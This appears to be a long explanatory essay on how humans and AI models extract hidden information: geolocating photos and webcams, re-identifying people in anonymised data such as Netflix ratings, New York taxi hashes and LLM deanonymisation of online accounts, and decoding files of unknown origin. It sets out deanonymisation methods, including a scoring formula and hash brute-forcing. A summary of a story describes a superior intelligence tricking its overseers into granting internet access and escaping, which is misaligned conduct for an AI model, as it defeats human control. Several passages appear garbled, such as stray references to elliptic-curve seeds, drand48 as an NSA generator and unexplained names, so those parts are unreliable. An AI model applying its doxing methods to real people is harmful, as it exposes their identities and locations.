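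Overlapping clues provide less information together than the sum of what each provides alone. In one of the scenes, the player first noticed snow poles, which are common in the Nordic countries. Those countries cover about 1.3 million square kilometres, so the poles supplied about 7 bits. The long dashes on the road then narrowed the location to Norway. The dashes alone would have supplied almost 9 bits, but after the poles they added only 2. The player still needed a little over 7 bits to find the right part of Norway.

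In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a similar calculation to measure how much AI models reveal about where people took their photographs. Their score combines the Earth's land area with the mean and median errors, and also allows for refusals to answer. They multiply it by 100 for easier comparison, so their average of 1,419 for the main group of models means about 14.2 bits, enough to narrow the world's land to a circle with a radius of 50 km. The photographs were mostly new ones from California, and the models did better than 268 people without special training.

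Californian law counts a location as precise if it is accurate to within 564 metres. A circle of that radius covers one square kilometre, so a solver needs 27 bits of information to get that close. GPT-5 did so for 22 per cent of photographs when given three guesses for each.

### PIGEON and its successors

In 2023 PIGEON, built at Stanford University, became the first system to reliably beat a GeoGuessr professional, winning six games out of six. Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023) started from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match 400 million pictures with their captions. They then trained PIGEON on 100,000 places from the game, using four pictures of each place that together covered every direction.

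The researchers first trained CLIP further on captions generated from each picture's coordinates and other records. The captions gave the region, climate, month, camera direction and side of the road people drive on. The researchers then divided the world into 2,203 cells, mostly along administrative borders, and trained the system to choose the right cell, with partial credit for nearby cells. Finally, the system compared the new picture with training pictures from the five most likely cells and chose the place that looked most similar.

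PIGEON placed 40.4 per cent of 5,000 test locations within 25 km of their true position and 92 per cent in the right country, with a median error of 44 km. The median error was below 10 km in the most densely populated fifth of the locations, while tunnels, forests and open water were among the hardest cases. Haas and colleagues found that plants, road markings, utility posts and signs influenced its guesses. Guides written by GeoGuessr players describe similar clues, though PIGEON had not been taught those guides.

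The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Removing the extra captions raised the median error from 44 to 58 km. In a simpler version, replacing administrative borders with plain rectangles raised it from 55.5 to 60.6 km. They had chosen borders because road signs and markings change there, but the system could evidently learn most of this from the pictures. Cutting the input from four pictures to one raised the error much more, from 61 to 131 km.

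PIGEON needed very little understanding of people in the usual sense. It had to learn what people build and where, and photographs labelled with coordinates can teach that without explaining why people want roads. A similar system could perhaps do well with almost no model of human thought, as long as it was trained on images of the human world. PIGEON doesn't settle this, because it was built on CLIP, which had already been trained on hundreds of millions of captions written by people.

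Haas and colleagues trained a sister model, PIGEOTTO, on about 4.5 million photographs from Flickr and Wikipedia. On a standard set of internet photographs, it placed 36.7 per cent within 25 km of their true location. On Street View pictures from places that were mostly missing from its training data, the figure fell to 9.2 per cent. Within 750 km, the two results were much closer, at 72.4 and 65.7 per cent. PIGEOTTO had apparently learned to recognise whole regions, but needed training photographs from a place, or from close by, to find the right city. The comparison isn't perfect, because the Street View set also has fewer famous landmarks.

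Specialised systems have kept improving. *SpotAgent* (2026) places 40.4 per cent of the same internet photographs within 25 km of where they were taken, compared with 36.7 per cent for PIGEOTTO. *Pinpoint* (2026) provides better evidence about unfamiliar places, because none of the pictures in its street-view test were taken within 1 km of a training picture. It beat the previous best method by 1.9 to 4.1 percentage points at naming the country, region and city.

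General-purpose models can now do the task too. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Places*, tested ten of them on 6,152 street photographs from 396 cities. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country for 92.4 per cent and had a median error of 4.2 km. City streets are easier to place than random country roads, so this error is not directly comparable with PIGEON's 44 km. On 220 unpublished photographs the researchers had taken themselves, Gemini's median error was 0.7 km, so it had not simply memorised the pictures, though it may have seen others of the same places.

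Talreja and colleagues found that the best human player named the right country 97.3 per cent of the time, compared with 91.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 88.4 per cent for GPT-5, both models from 2025. In September 2026 Anthropic said its models were approaching "superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". Postma and Ramalho (2026) tested this claim for the investigative group Bellingcat in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* They found big improvements but concluded that humans still play a key role.

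### Hiding the clues

Models' own explanations are an unreliable guide to what they rely on. In one of Talreja and colleagues' examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly placed a scene in Ukraine. Its explanation was that it had read faint Cyrillic letters on a bus stop and confirmed the village on Google Maps, which it could not access. In another, it identified a roadside post as the standard German design, but the road was in Czechia. The models often seemed to choose a place first and find reasons afterwards.

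Covering up part of a picture is a better test. Li and colleagues masked text such as street signs, shop names and number plates, and compared the results with those for the unmasked pictures. They used the city photographs and a second set of pictures of American businesses and attractions, many of them indoors.

| Photographs | Model | Right city, with text | Right city, text masked | Median error, with text | Median error, text masked |
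|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City streets worldwide | o3 | 46.6% | 24.0% | 3.7 km | 186.9 km |
| City streets worldwide | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8% | 21.0% | 2.6 km | 110.6 km |
| American businesses | o3 | 26.1% | 18.9% | 192.3 km | 248.7 km |
| American businesses | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.9% | 21.4% | 146.3 km | 167.1 km |

We can convert the errors into bits by treating each median error as the radius of a circle. On the city streets, the models had about 22 bits of information about the location with the text and 10 to 12 without it, so the text provided around 11 bits. On the American pictures it provided less than one. A sign in Indonesian narrows the location to a few countries, while the name of a chain restaurant barely narrows it within the United States. Writing is probably the most human clue in a street scene, and removing it from the city streets took away about half of the models'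 information. The rest came from a mixture of buildings, roads, plants and light, which this test cannot separate.

To separate some of these clues, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?*, trained versions of CLIP to distinguish eight areas of Los Angeles, then erased one kind of thing at a time from the test pictures and filled in the gaps. In one version, removing vegetation changed 7.9 per cent of the answers and removing the sky changed 5.7 per cent, while removing vehicles or text changed less than 2 per cent. Vegetation and sky seem to matter more than text here, but all eight areas have signs in the same languages. About 80 per cent of the test pictures also came from within 50 metres of a training picture, so the model may have been recognising particular trees.

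Tests that remove one clue at a time probably underestimate how much a model depends on human-made things as a whole. *GeoCloak* (2026), which describes a way to protect photographs from geolocation, reports that models often start from a distinctive clue such as a shop sign. If that clue is removed, a model may rely more on others, such as bollards or roofs, and still find the same place. A test that removed all human-made things at once would be more useful. PIGEON's trouble with forests and open water suggests that the results would be much worse, though not hopeless. From a close-up of leaves, PIGEOTTO guessed a place 671 km from the right one, which still provides about 7 bits of information about the location.

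Li and colleagues also compared results by country. Most models did well in the United States, Australia and western Europe, but the weakest rarely recognised some other countries. The researchers suspect that the training data included few pictures of those countries, though they had no count of the training pictures to check this. Another possible explanation is that some places have fewer distinctive features.

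### Finding a camera by daylight

A fixed outdoor camera can reveal its location even if it shows only a blank wall. The length of the day depends on latitude, and the time of solar noon, halfway between sunrise and sunset, depends on longitude. Someone with accurate times for the pictures can therefore calculate the camera's coordinates.

For latitude, the solver needs the sun's declination, which is the latitude where the sun passes directly overhead on that date. Ignoring the slight bending of light by the air, the rule is:

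cos(15° × half the length of the day in hours) = −tan(latitude) × tan(declination)

If a camera records 16 hours between sunrise and sunset on 21 June, when the sun's declination is 23.4° north, the camera is at about 49° north. Half of the 16 hours is 8 hours, in which the Earth turns 120°, and the cosine of 120° is −0.5. Dividing 0.5 by the tangent of the declination, 0.433, gives 1.15, which is the tangent of the latitude.

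For longitude, suppose the sun rose at 09:00 and set at 01:00 the next morning by Universal Time, the world's standard clock. Solar noon, halfway between the two, was at 17:00, five hours after noon at Greenwich. The Earth turns 15° an hour, so the camera is about 75° west of Greenwich. Solar noon at Greenwich drifts from 12:00 by up to about 16 minutes over the year, so the result needs a small correction. In late June it is about two minutes, or half a degree.

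Locating a real camera takes many days of pictures. An error of one minute in solar noon shifts the estimated longitude by a quarter of a degree, which is 28 km at the equator. Clouds and nearby hills can change when the scene appears to get light. Near the equinoxes, every place has about 12 hours of daylight, so day length is almost no help in estimating latitude.

In *Geolocating Static Cameras* (2007), Jacobs, Satkin and colleagues tested this kind of method on 538 webcams in the United States. They compared changes in each camera's pictures with a computed map of where the sun was shining at the same moments. The results were very similar to those from a program that looked for dawn and measured the length of the day. The paper's best-known result, placing most cameras within 50 miles, came from comparing the cameras' pictures with satellite pictures, which also showed the clouds.

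*Webcam Geo-localization using Aggregate Light Levels*, a later study by Jacobs, Miskell and Pless, used only the average brightness of each picture and the time it was taken. For each possible location, their program calculates how high the sun was when the camera took each picture, then plots brightness against the sun's height. The points form a clear curve at the right location, with a sharp change when the sun is about 6° below the horizon, but scatter at a wrong one. The program chooses the location with the least scatter and needs no prior information about how the camera responds to light.

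With a year of pictures from 633 webcams around the world, the daylight method located about half of the webcams to within 100 km and three-quarters to within about 200 km. Using more than 90 days of pictures improved the results little. An error of 100 km corresponds to about 12 bits of information, roughly what Gemini 2.5 Pro got from a picture of a city street with the text masked. Gemini needed only one picture but had been trained on an enormous number of others, while the daylight method needed thousands of pictures and a few equations. Biologists had already used the times of dawn and dusk to track tagged elephant seals.

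The sun is less useful in a single photograph. If the time is known, the length of an upright object's shadow gives the sun's height, which places the camera somewhere on a large circle around the point where the sun is overhead. *Validating the Contextual Information of Outdoor Images for Photo Misuse Detection* (2018) reports an error of about 3° in the estimated height, which shifts the circle by some 330 km. The sun's direction would pick out a point on the circle, but only if the solver knows which way the camera is facing. Satellite images are easier in this respect, and *SUNDIAL* (2023) uses a known time and the sun's estimated direction to find their location to within about 4 miles.

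An AI that knew astronomy but nothing about people could in principle locate a webcam from daylight. It would still depend on two human conventions, Universal Time and Greenwich as zero longitude. The method in *Toward fully automatic geo-location and geo-orientation of static outdoor cameras* (Jacobs, Roman and Pless, 2008) also requires accurate times and a camera that stays still. If the clock kept steady time but was set an hour wrong, the latitude would hardly change, but the longitude would be off by 15°. The AI could still work out how far east one camera was of another if both used the same wrong clock.

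The solver in the example also needs a map or satellite picture to learn much about the place from its coordinates. The solver can work out 49° north and 75° west without ever having heard of Canada. A satellite picture marked with coordinates would show forest and lakes there, but to report that the camera is in Quebec, the solver would need a map on which people had written the name.

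## Naming people in anonymous data

An organisation that publishes records about its customers or patients usually removes the names first. A solver can often show that a record fits only one person, but needs auxiliary data to name that person. Auxiliary data is a second source that contains names and shares some facts with the anonymous records.

In the 1990s a Massachusetts agency released insurance claims for 135,000 patients without their names. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) describes how the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney identified the state governor's hospital record by comparing the claims with the voter list for the city of Cambridge, which cost $20. Both files gave each person's date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code. Those facts already made the governor's record stand out among the claims, but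 only the voter list connected them to his name.

Sweeney later estimated that the same three facts single out about 87 per cent of Americans. A rough count in bits shows why. Sex gives 1 bit, a date of birth within the last 80 years nearly 15, and one of about 40,000 ZIP codes another 15, for a total of about 31. Picking one person out of the US population takes only 28 bits, and picking one out of everyone on Earth takes 33.

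Movements are just as distinctive. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied fifteen months of phone records from one and a half million people. The records gave the hour and the nearest antenna. According to OODA Loop's *unique in the crowd the privacy bounds of human mobility* (2013), they found that four points in place and time are enough to single out 95 per cent of the users. Singling out one user in 1.5 million takes 20.5 bits of information, so each of the four points has to supply about five.

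Blurring the data does surprisingly little to protect anonymity. The researchers found that uniqueness falls roughly as the tenth root of the resolution, so making the records ten times coarser reduces uniqueness by only about a fifth.

Yet the study named none of the 1.5 million people. To find a particular person's trace, someone would have to know four places that person had been, and when. Home and work addresses can also be enough. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* describes an earlier study in which someone who knew both addresses could have identified up to 35 per cent of a network's users from their two most visited phone towers.

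### Eight film ratings

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million for a better way to predict which films its subscribers would like. To help contestants, it published about 100 million dated ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without their names. Identifying one of these subscribers takes 19 bits of information.

Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, asked how much somebody would need to know about a subscriber's viewing to find that subscriber's record. Suppose a colleague has mentioned a few films, whether she liked them and roughly when she saw them. The program goes through all 480,189 records and gives each one a score:

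score = sum over the known films of (1 ÷ log n) × (e^(−r/1.5) + e^(−d/30))

In this formula, n is the number of subscribers who rated the film, r is the difference in stars between the colleague's opinion and the rating in the record, and d is the difference in days. A film that isn't in the record adds nothing to the total. The second bracket is 2 when the stars and date both match exactly, and about 1.1 when the rating is off by one star and the date by two weeks, so a small mistake lowers the total without ruling the record out.

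The first bracket gives more weight to obscure films. A film that 100 people rated counts two and a half times as much as one that 100,000 people rated. Measured in bits, the difference should be even larger. Knowing that someone rated the obscure film narrows the search to 100 records, which provides 12 bits of information, while knowing that they rated the popular film provides just over 2.

The program then accepts the best-scoring record only if its score beats the second best by more than 1.5 times the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Otherwise it reports no match. This rule matters because Netflix had published the records of only about an eighth of its subscribers, so the right person might not be in the data. When Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted a target's record and ran the program again, it usually reported correctly that the record was missing.

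Eight ratings were enough to single out 99 per cent of the records, even if two were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. Two ratings were enough for 68 per cent of the records if the dates were right to within three days. For the rest, two ratings cut the 480,189 candidates to around eight, so identifying the right one took about 3 more bits of information.

Making a database much larger gives people little extra protection, because the number of facts a solver needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of records. Suppose that a wrong record agrees with any one known fact half the time. After 26 facts, the chance that any wrong record in the Netflix data still agrees with all of them is below 1 per cent. For a database of everyone on Earth, 17,000 times larger, 40 facts would be enough. Most films rule out far more than half of the wrong records, so eight films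 were plenty.

All these tests used facts taken from the Netflix records, so they measured uniqueness. To attach records to people, Narayanan and Shmatikov used the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where users rate films publicly, often under their real names. They tested only a few dozen IMDb users, because the site's terms restrict automated copying. Two of these users matched Netflix records that scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next-best match. For nearly all the others, the gap was no more than 2.

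Nobody confirmed the two matches. Gaps that large are very hard to explain by chance, but as Narayanan and Shmatikov acknowledged, a few dozen users is too small a sample to show what share of subscribers could be named this way.

The scoring needed hardly any knowledge of people. It would work on any records in which each individual has a few items out of thousands, such as films rated by fans or feeders visited by tagged birds. A program without a model of humans could run it if given both lists. Narayanan and Shmatikov then inferred one user's politics from his strong opinions about *Fahrenheit 9/11*, which required knowing much more about people.

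### Licence numbers in New York taxis

Sometimes the solver can undo the anonymisation itself. New York's taxi commission released records of more than 173 million trips in response to a freedom of information request. It had replaced each driver's licence number and each cab's number with its MD5 hash, a 128-bit code that is very hard to reverse if the original number could be anything.

The engineer Vijay Pandurangan heard that one driver in the data seemed to be doing an implausible amount of business. He recognised the driver's code as the MD5 hash of the character 0, so the apparent driver was a data error. From this match he could also tell how the commission had made all the other codes.

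Licence numbers in New York have six digits, or seven starting with a 5, and cab numbers follow a few fixed patterns such as 5X55. Pandurangan counted about 22 million possible numbers. A computer hashed all of them in under two minutes, and he could then look up each code in the resulting table. Knowing the formats reduced the search from 128 bits to about 24. Similarly, knowing the random number generator left only 48 of the 160 bits to find in the elliptic-curve seeds.

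Pandurangan got licence numbers from the table and names from a public list of licensed drivers. With both, anyone could work out a driver's income and perhaps where the driver lived. The data did not include passengers, but photographs could link some of them to their trips. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* notes that paparazzi pictures of celebrities often show the number of the cab.

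If the commission had given every driver a random code, knowing the formats would not have helped, but the trips themselves would still have been distinctive. The commission has since dealt with both problems. According to Northeastern University's *Project 4*, a course exercise based on the case, the published files now omit the codes and give broad zones instead of exact coordinates.

### The case that the risk is overstated

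El Emam and colleagues suspected that a few famous cases had led people to overestimate how easy re-identification is. They searched the literature up to 2010 and found only fourteen attacks that had re-identified individuals. On average the attackers re-identified 26 per cent of the records, but many of the databases were small, and the plausible range ran from 5 to 48 per cent.

Twelve of the fourteen attacks used data that had not been anonymised to a recognised standard. The American standard for health records, for example, requires publishers to remove 18 types of identifier, including full dates and areas smaller than a state. They may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if those digits cover more than 20,000 people. The governor's record would have broken both rules, because it included a full date of birth and a five-digit ZIP code. In the one attack on health data that met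 the standard, researchers correctly identified 2 of 15,000 patients.

Unpublished attacks could also change the average. Researchers may not bother to report failures, and people who succeed for bad reasons have cause to keep quiet. The reviewers disclosed in *Correction* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2015) that El Emam had founded a company called Privacy Analytics and that all four of them did paid consulting on de-identification.

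The review makes a good case for short tables with the dates and places removed, but a weaker one for long records of what people did. Netflix's data would have failed the health standard because it included dates, but deleting them would not have solved the problem. Narayanan and Shmatikov found that someone who had no dates but knew six of eight films outside the 500 most popular could still single out 84 per cent of subscribers. Removing times and places from phone traces would destroy the data, because a trace is a record of where a phone was and when.

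A later study, *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, found that adding more people does little to hide anyone. Its lowest estimate of the risk was 22 per cent, whereas a United Nations data centre treats 5 per cent as acceptable. But *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* found no published method of re-identifying patients from doctors' notes that works when a secure system stops users from bringing in other data. That supports El Emam's side in practice and fits the view that uniqueness is harmless until somebody finds a second source.

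### Language models and ordinary text

The Netflix method needs two tables with matching columns, but most of what people write online is ordinary prose. Until recently, only a patient investigator could connect an anonymous commenter with a named person. According to *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), the expertise and manual labour that older attacks required limited their use in practice, and language models can reduce that limit.

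In an early test, reported in *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave language models comments by Reddit users and asked for the users' personal details. The test used 520 profiles labelled by hand with eight attributes, such as age, occupation, income and birthplace, according to *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023). GPT-4's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time. People could make similar inferences, but the models did so at about a hundredth of the cost.

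Details of this kind narrow down who someone might be without naming them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes matching such details against other profiles. The main test used 987 people who had linked their accounts on the discussion site Hacker News to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers from the accounts, then tried to match each LinkedIn profile with the right account among about 89,000. Language models summarised the text, a similarity search produced a shortlist, and a stronger model compared the candidates and could decline to choose.

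The researchers adjusted the program's confidence threshold for making a guess and counted how many of the 987 people it then matched correctly.

| Method | Matched when 90% of guesses are right | Matched when 99% of guesses are right |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix-style scoring of listed attributes | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Similarity search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Similarity search, then reasoning about the shortlist | 54.2% | 45.1% |

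The Netflix-style program also used a language model to read the comments, but it could use only a fixed list of 332 attributes, such as employers and programming languages. Much of the difference therefore comes from clues outside that list, and from judging whether those clues belong together. Similarity search finds plausible people, but it is bad at detecting when the most plausible one is wrong.

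More text made people easier to find. In a test with film discussions on Reddit, the program matched 3 per cent of users who had mentioned one film in both halves of the data, and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. Adding more candidates again gave people limited protection. As the number of candidate accounts on Hacker News rose from 1,000 to 89,000, the share of users matched correctly fell only from 68 to 55 per cent, with 90 per cent of the program's guesses right.

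These figures probably overstate the danger to someone who is trying to hide. People who link their accounts may not care much about anonymity, and they may reveal more in their comments. Lermen and colleagues could hardly avoid using such people, since they needed to know the right answers. Their models may also have seen some of the comments during training.

### Memory, search and general knowledge

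A language model could name someone by drawing on a general understanding of people, a memory of that particular person, or a web search. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tried to separate memory from search. They had a model write 822 interviews based on public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, and removed the names. They then asked other models to identify the people, with and without a search engine.

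Three models with downloadable weights identified between 15 and 28 per cent of the people without searching. With search, the best models reached 47 to 48 per cent, but some of these identifications relied on memory. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, used the right name in a query before any search result had shown it for 22 per cent of the interviews. For another 19 per cent, the name appeared in the results first. When Wen and Li removed the search engine, Kimi K3 could still name 81 per cent of the people it had apparently remembered, but only 25 per cent of those it had found by searching.

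Once the right person's name appeared in the search results, the models identified that person 91 per cent of the time. But even the model that searched most successfully brought up the right name for only 53 per cent of the interviews. Better reasoning might lead to better searches, but the main limit was the auxiliary data.

A model can identify more people from memory when its training data includes a lot of their writing. Iyyer (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 55 per cent of 15,000 anonymous reviews for a machine learning conference in 2020. The reviews had never been public, and the model had no web access, no list of candidates and no writing samples for comparison. It also identified the username for 69 per cent of comments by very active Reddit users.

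Accuracy depended on how much of the author's writing had been in the training data. A model's stated familiarity with someone also predicted whether it could recognise that person's writing. The task therefore still relied on auxiliary data, which was stored in the model's weights. The amount stored seems to vary a great deal between models, since 一水 (2026), in *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁*, reports a score of only 5.4 per cent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the same reviews.

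General knowledge of people is harder to isolate, because nobody can remove it from a model and leave the rest intact. Wen and Li's attempts to protect the interviews give some idea of how much it matters. They took 143 interviews in which at least one model had identified the speaker, and masked the remaining names of places, companies and so on. At least one model still identified the speaker in 85 per cent of them. Ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and a length of time, were enough.

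Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, roughly halving the models' average success. But several models detected that the new details conflicted with the rest, attributed this to mistakes in the transcript and kept the right candidate. This takes some knowledge of how people conduct and record interviews. A program that only counted matching facts would have lowered the right person's score.

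So the models seem to use general knowledge, memory and search, in proportions that depend on the task. They use general knowledge to find clues in the prose, and memory or search to find the name. Neither memory nor search can supply the name of someone about whom nothing is public. Wen and Li caution that we can learn little about the general population from their results, because everyone in their test had a public presence online.

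### What anonymous records reveal by themselves

A solver can learn a good deal without auxiliary data. *Tracking Human Mobility Using WiFi Signals* followed students whose phones recorded the WiFi routers around them. A typical phone picked up about 22,000 different routers, but an average of 20 per person covered 90 per cent of the time, and four were enough for some students.

Suppose a program receives such records for a whole city, with a random number for each phone and each router. It can group the records by phone and discover that most phones spend about eight hours of every 24 beside one router and much of the day beside another, and that this pattern changes on two days out of seven. Phones that spend nearly every night beside the same router form small groups, which we would call households. If someone replaces a phone, the program can link the new number to the old one because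 they share a routine. It can find all of this structure without names, a map or any prior idea of what a person is.

A program without knowledge of human life lacks the meaning of the places in the data. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* assumes that a user's two most visited places are home and work, and that the third is perhaps a school or a shopping mall. This is a sensible guess for anyone who knows how people live. A program with no information about sleep might correctly infer only that phones are taken somewhere at night to recharge.

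Still, the program has learned when people move, how regular they are and whom they stay near. This is a human model by Kumar and Garrabrant's broad definition, and a far richer one than a table of letter frequencies. Contestants in the Netflix contest also built models of human taste from records without names, to predict what people would enjoy. Removing names from an AI's training data would therefore do little to keep it from modelling people, and its developers would have to remove the records themselves.

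The structure also makes any later auxiliary data more useful. Finding one phone among 1.5 million takes 20.5 bits of information. But if a solver learns who owns one phone in a household of four, and knows that the owner has a daughter living there, finding her phone among the other three takes only 1.6 bits.

A solver who can look up the routers' real positions hardly needs a database of names. According to the WiFi study, fewer than 20 queries to a commercial location service would show where a person spends 90 per cent of the time. Someone could then go to the address where the phone is at night and read the name on the letterbox. Under European guidance, assessing this kind of risk includes checking whether anyone can single out a person in the data and whether anyone can link the records to others.

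## Decoding a file of unknown origin, and physics from a falling apple

Everyone who solved the cases above knew that people had made the data, and usually had a good idea which people. The characters in Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* don't have that advantage. Stars all over the galaxy brighten or dim, one a second, each by a factor of exactly 256, and astronomers on Earth treat these two kinds of change as a stream of bits.

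The humans in the story have an average IQ of 140, but they begin much as Tutte did, by looking for repeats. Each group of 32 bits resembles the next, and the stream roughly repeats itself after 16,384 bits, or 512 groups, which suggests a grid 512 cells wide. The stars stop after a month and a half, having filled 256 rows. After years of study, two theories remain: that the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, or that it is a cellular automaton, a set of cells that change according to a fixed rule. To check that a theory does more than fit the data it came from, the physicists show new students only the first 32 rows and test the students' ideas on the other 224.

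A second grid arrives ten years later and is consistent with small movements of the five-dimensional objects. A third, ten years after that, shows how those movements speed up or slow down, and the physicists have to revise their laws. Much later the humans work out how the senders think, trick them into granting internet access and escape into their world. The humans represent an AI that thinks far faster than its makers.

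Yudkowsky also claims that in our own universe, a superintelligence watching a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. It might still prefer Newton's theory, but Einstein's would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". One frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass. A summary quoted in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* makes the milder claim that a huge team could work out something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames.

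### A contest solved in two days

A story can't show that such decoding is possible, because its author decides what the data contains. In June 2022 a member of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, set up a contest to test the idea. A sceptic there had recently argued that people could not decode a binary file unless its encoding was trivial. The organiser posted a file of 134,080 bits with a cover story about a friend at NASA who emails it to a codebreaker and asks what to make of it. Readers had two weeks to describe the process that had generated the file, ideally with a short program that reproduced it, and they did so in two days.

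Readers soon noticed a pattern that repeated every 64 bits, or eight bytes. When one of them drew the file as an image eight bytes wide, vertical stripes appeared. The last byte of every eight-byte block had one of only four values.

Many programs store numbers with a fractional part in a standard 64-bit format called double-precision floating point. A reader tried this format and got 2,095 numbers, all between −4 and 4.2. The first few were 1.3, 2.1, −0.5, 0.65, 1.05, 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15. The format can represent numbers with more than 300 digits, so a wrong guess would be very unlikely to produce such small numbers with so few decimal places.

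Some numbers were half of an earlier one, as 0.65 is half of 1.3, and others came in pairs such as −1.15 and 1.15. Another reader worked out the whole rule from these patterns. Each step takes the next two numbers in the list, x and y. If either is bigger than 2, ignoring minus signs, the step adds half of x to the end of the list and moves along one place. Otherwise it adds xy + 1, x − y and y − x, and moves along two.

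| Next two numbers | What the rule does | Numbers added |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 and 2.1 | halves 1.3 | 0.65 |
| 2.1 and −0.5 | halves 2.1 | 1.05 |
| −0.5 and 0.65 | multiplies and subtracts | 0.675, −1.15, 1.15 |
| 1.05 and 0.675 | multiplies and subtracts | 1.70875, 0.375, −0.375 |

The reader's program had fewer than 20 lines, started from 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5, and reproduced the file exactly. A program a few thousand bits long could not match 134,080 bits by luck.

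Several people complained that the test was unfair because the format is a human standard that the solvers already knew. The winner said that recognising it had saved a lot of time. The organiser regretted the choice, but thought the cover story had led many readers to reject the right format despite the evidence, because they thought aliens were unlikely to use it. Their beliefs about the sender had misled them, as Evans's beliefs about the Minoans had misled him.

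A solver who had never seen the format could probably have worked it out. The 64-bit blocks for 1.3 and 0.65 differ in only one bit, as do those for 1.15 and −1.15. One reader compared the blocks directly, without treating them as numbers, and found that the most similar pairs lay along straight lines when plotted by their positions in the file. This showed that later blocks depended on much earlier ones. The solver would still have had to guess that one bit gives the sign, 11 give a power of two and 52 give the digits. They could then have checked the guess against the rule, because the subtractions come out right throughout the file only if the format is right.

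A solver who knew nothing about humans might also have concluded from the numbers that the sender counted in tens. When the early numbers are written as fractions, their denominators have no prime factors other than 2 and 5. Many of the 2s come from halving, but the 5s come from starting values the sender chose, such as 1.3, which is 13/10.

### Harder files

*Challenge* followed with a much harder puzzle. The program behind it was about as long as the solution to the first puzzle and used only whole-number arithmetic, logic and lists, but took nearly ten minutes to run. Its author did not expect anyone to solve it, and partly wanted to show how hard it is for people to recover even simple programs. Nobody had posted a solution there by May 2024, well before the AI models that solved Urquhart's ciphers existed.

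In the first contest each number depended on only one or two earlier ones, so readers could find part of the rule and test it, as one can test a single letter of a substitution cipher. A program that mixes its data for ten minutes may not allow such partial tests, because a nearly correct guess can produce completely different output. The extreme case is a cryptographic random number generator, which can be a short program whose output nobody can practically tell from noise. Solomonoff induction would find such a program because it has unlimited computing time. The NSA's generator, drand48, was much weaker, and Claude could work backwards through it.

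The sceptic also made a file, a 2.1-megabyte recording from an imaginary alien sensor. A solver undid a transformation that came with the puzzle and found that the data came in groups of seven bits. The solver drew the groups as an image, which was noisy but clearly two-dimensional, then kept only every fourth group and saw a crystal of bismuth, a metal. This took about an hour and a half. The sceptic had expected solvers to need to understand the transmission first, but this solver had not yet realised that the seventh bit of each group was for detecting errors.

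By the next day the solver had worked out most of the encoding, including the range of the random noise the sceptic had added. The solver also noticed traces of JPEG compression, a sign that the picture was an ordinary photograph from Earth. But to recognise bismuth, the solver had to know what bismuth looks like. The file also contained a block of 50 groups. The solver knew where the block began and ended and how to check it for errors, but could identify its purpose only as "some kind of header".

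Another forum member had predicted that whoever compressed such a file best would do so by modelling the scene it showed. A general-purpose compressor reduced the bismuth file to about 846,000 bytes. The solver separated the picture from the noise and got the file down to about 742,000 bytes, not counting the program needed to decompress it. Nearly two-thirds of what remained was noise. The solver pointed out that the decompressor would contain useful information about the file format but no useful model of the crystal.

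### What three frames of an apple can show

titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, examined the falling-apple claim in 2023. titotal assumed that the superintelligence could decode the images and asked what it could learn from them. The first few frames would be very informative. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, marks near its centre move further than marks near its edge. Some marks disappear on one side, and new ones appear on the other. A solid object turning in three dimensions explains all of this.

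The third frame makes it possible to calculate acceleration. If the apple is at heights h₁, h₂ and h₃ in three frames taken t seconds apart, then:

acceleration = (h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃) ÷ t²

At 30 frames a second on Earth, the part in brackets is about −1.1 centimetres. The learner needs a fourth frame to check whether the acceleration is constant. Each later frame adds less information, and titotal asks what frame 2,001 could reveal that the first 2,000 had not.

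Many laws would produce the same acceleration. The ground might pull on everything equally, the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or objects might speed up unless something stops them. Under Newton's law all masses attract one another, yet two apples falling side by side do not visibly move towards each other. To explain this, the learner has to imagine an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture, with its centre millions of times further away. One reader replied that anyone who has thought of attraction between masses could easily think of a planet. That seems fair, but it only makes Newton's law one possibility, and nothing in the frames favours it over the others.

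The apples do attract each other, but far too weakly for a webcam to detect. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, and in ten seconds each would move about a nanometre. (titotal gives a distance ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between heavy balls in the 18th century, he needed a specially built balance and a cage to keep out the wind.

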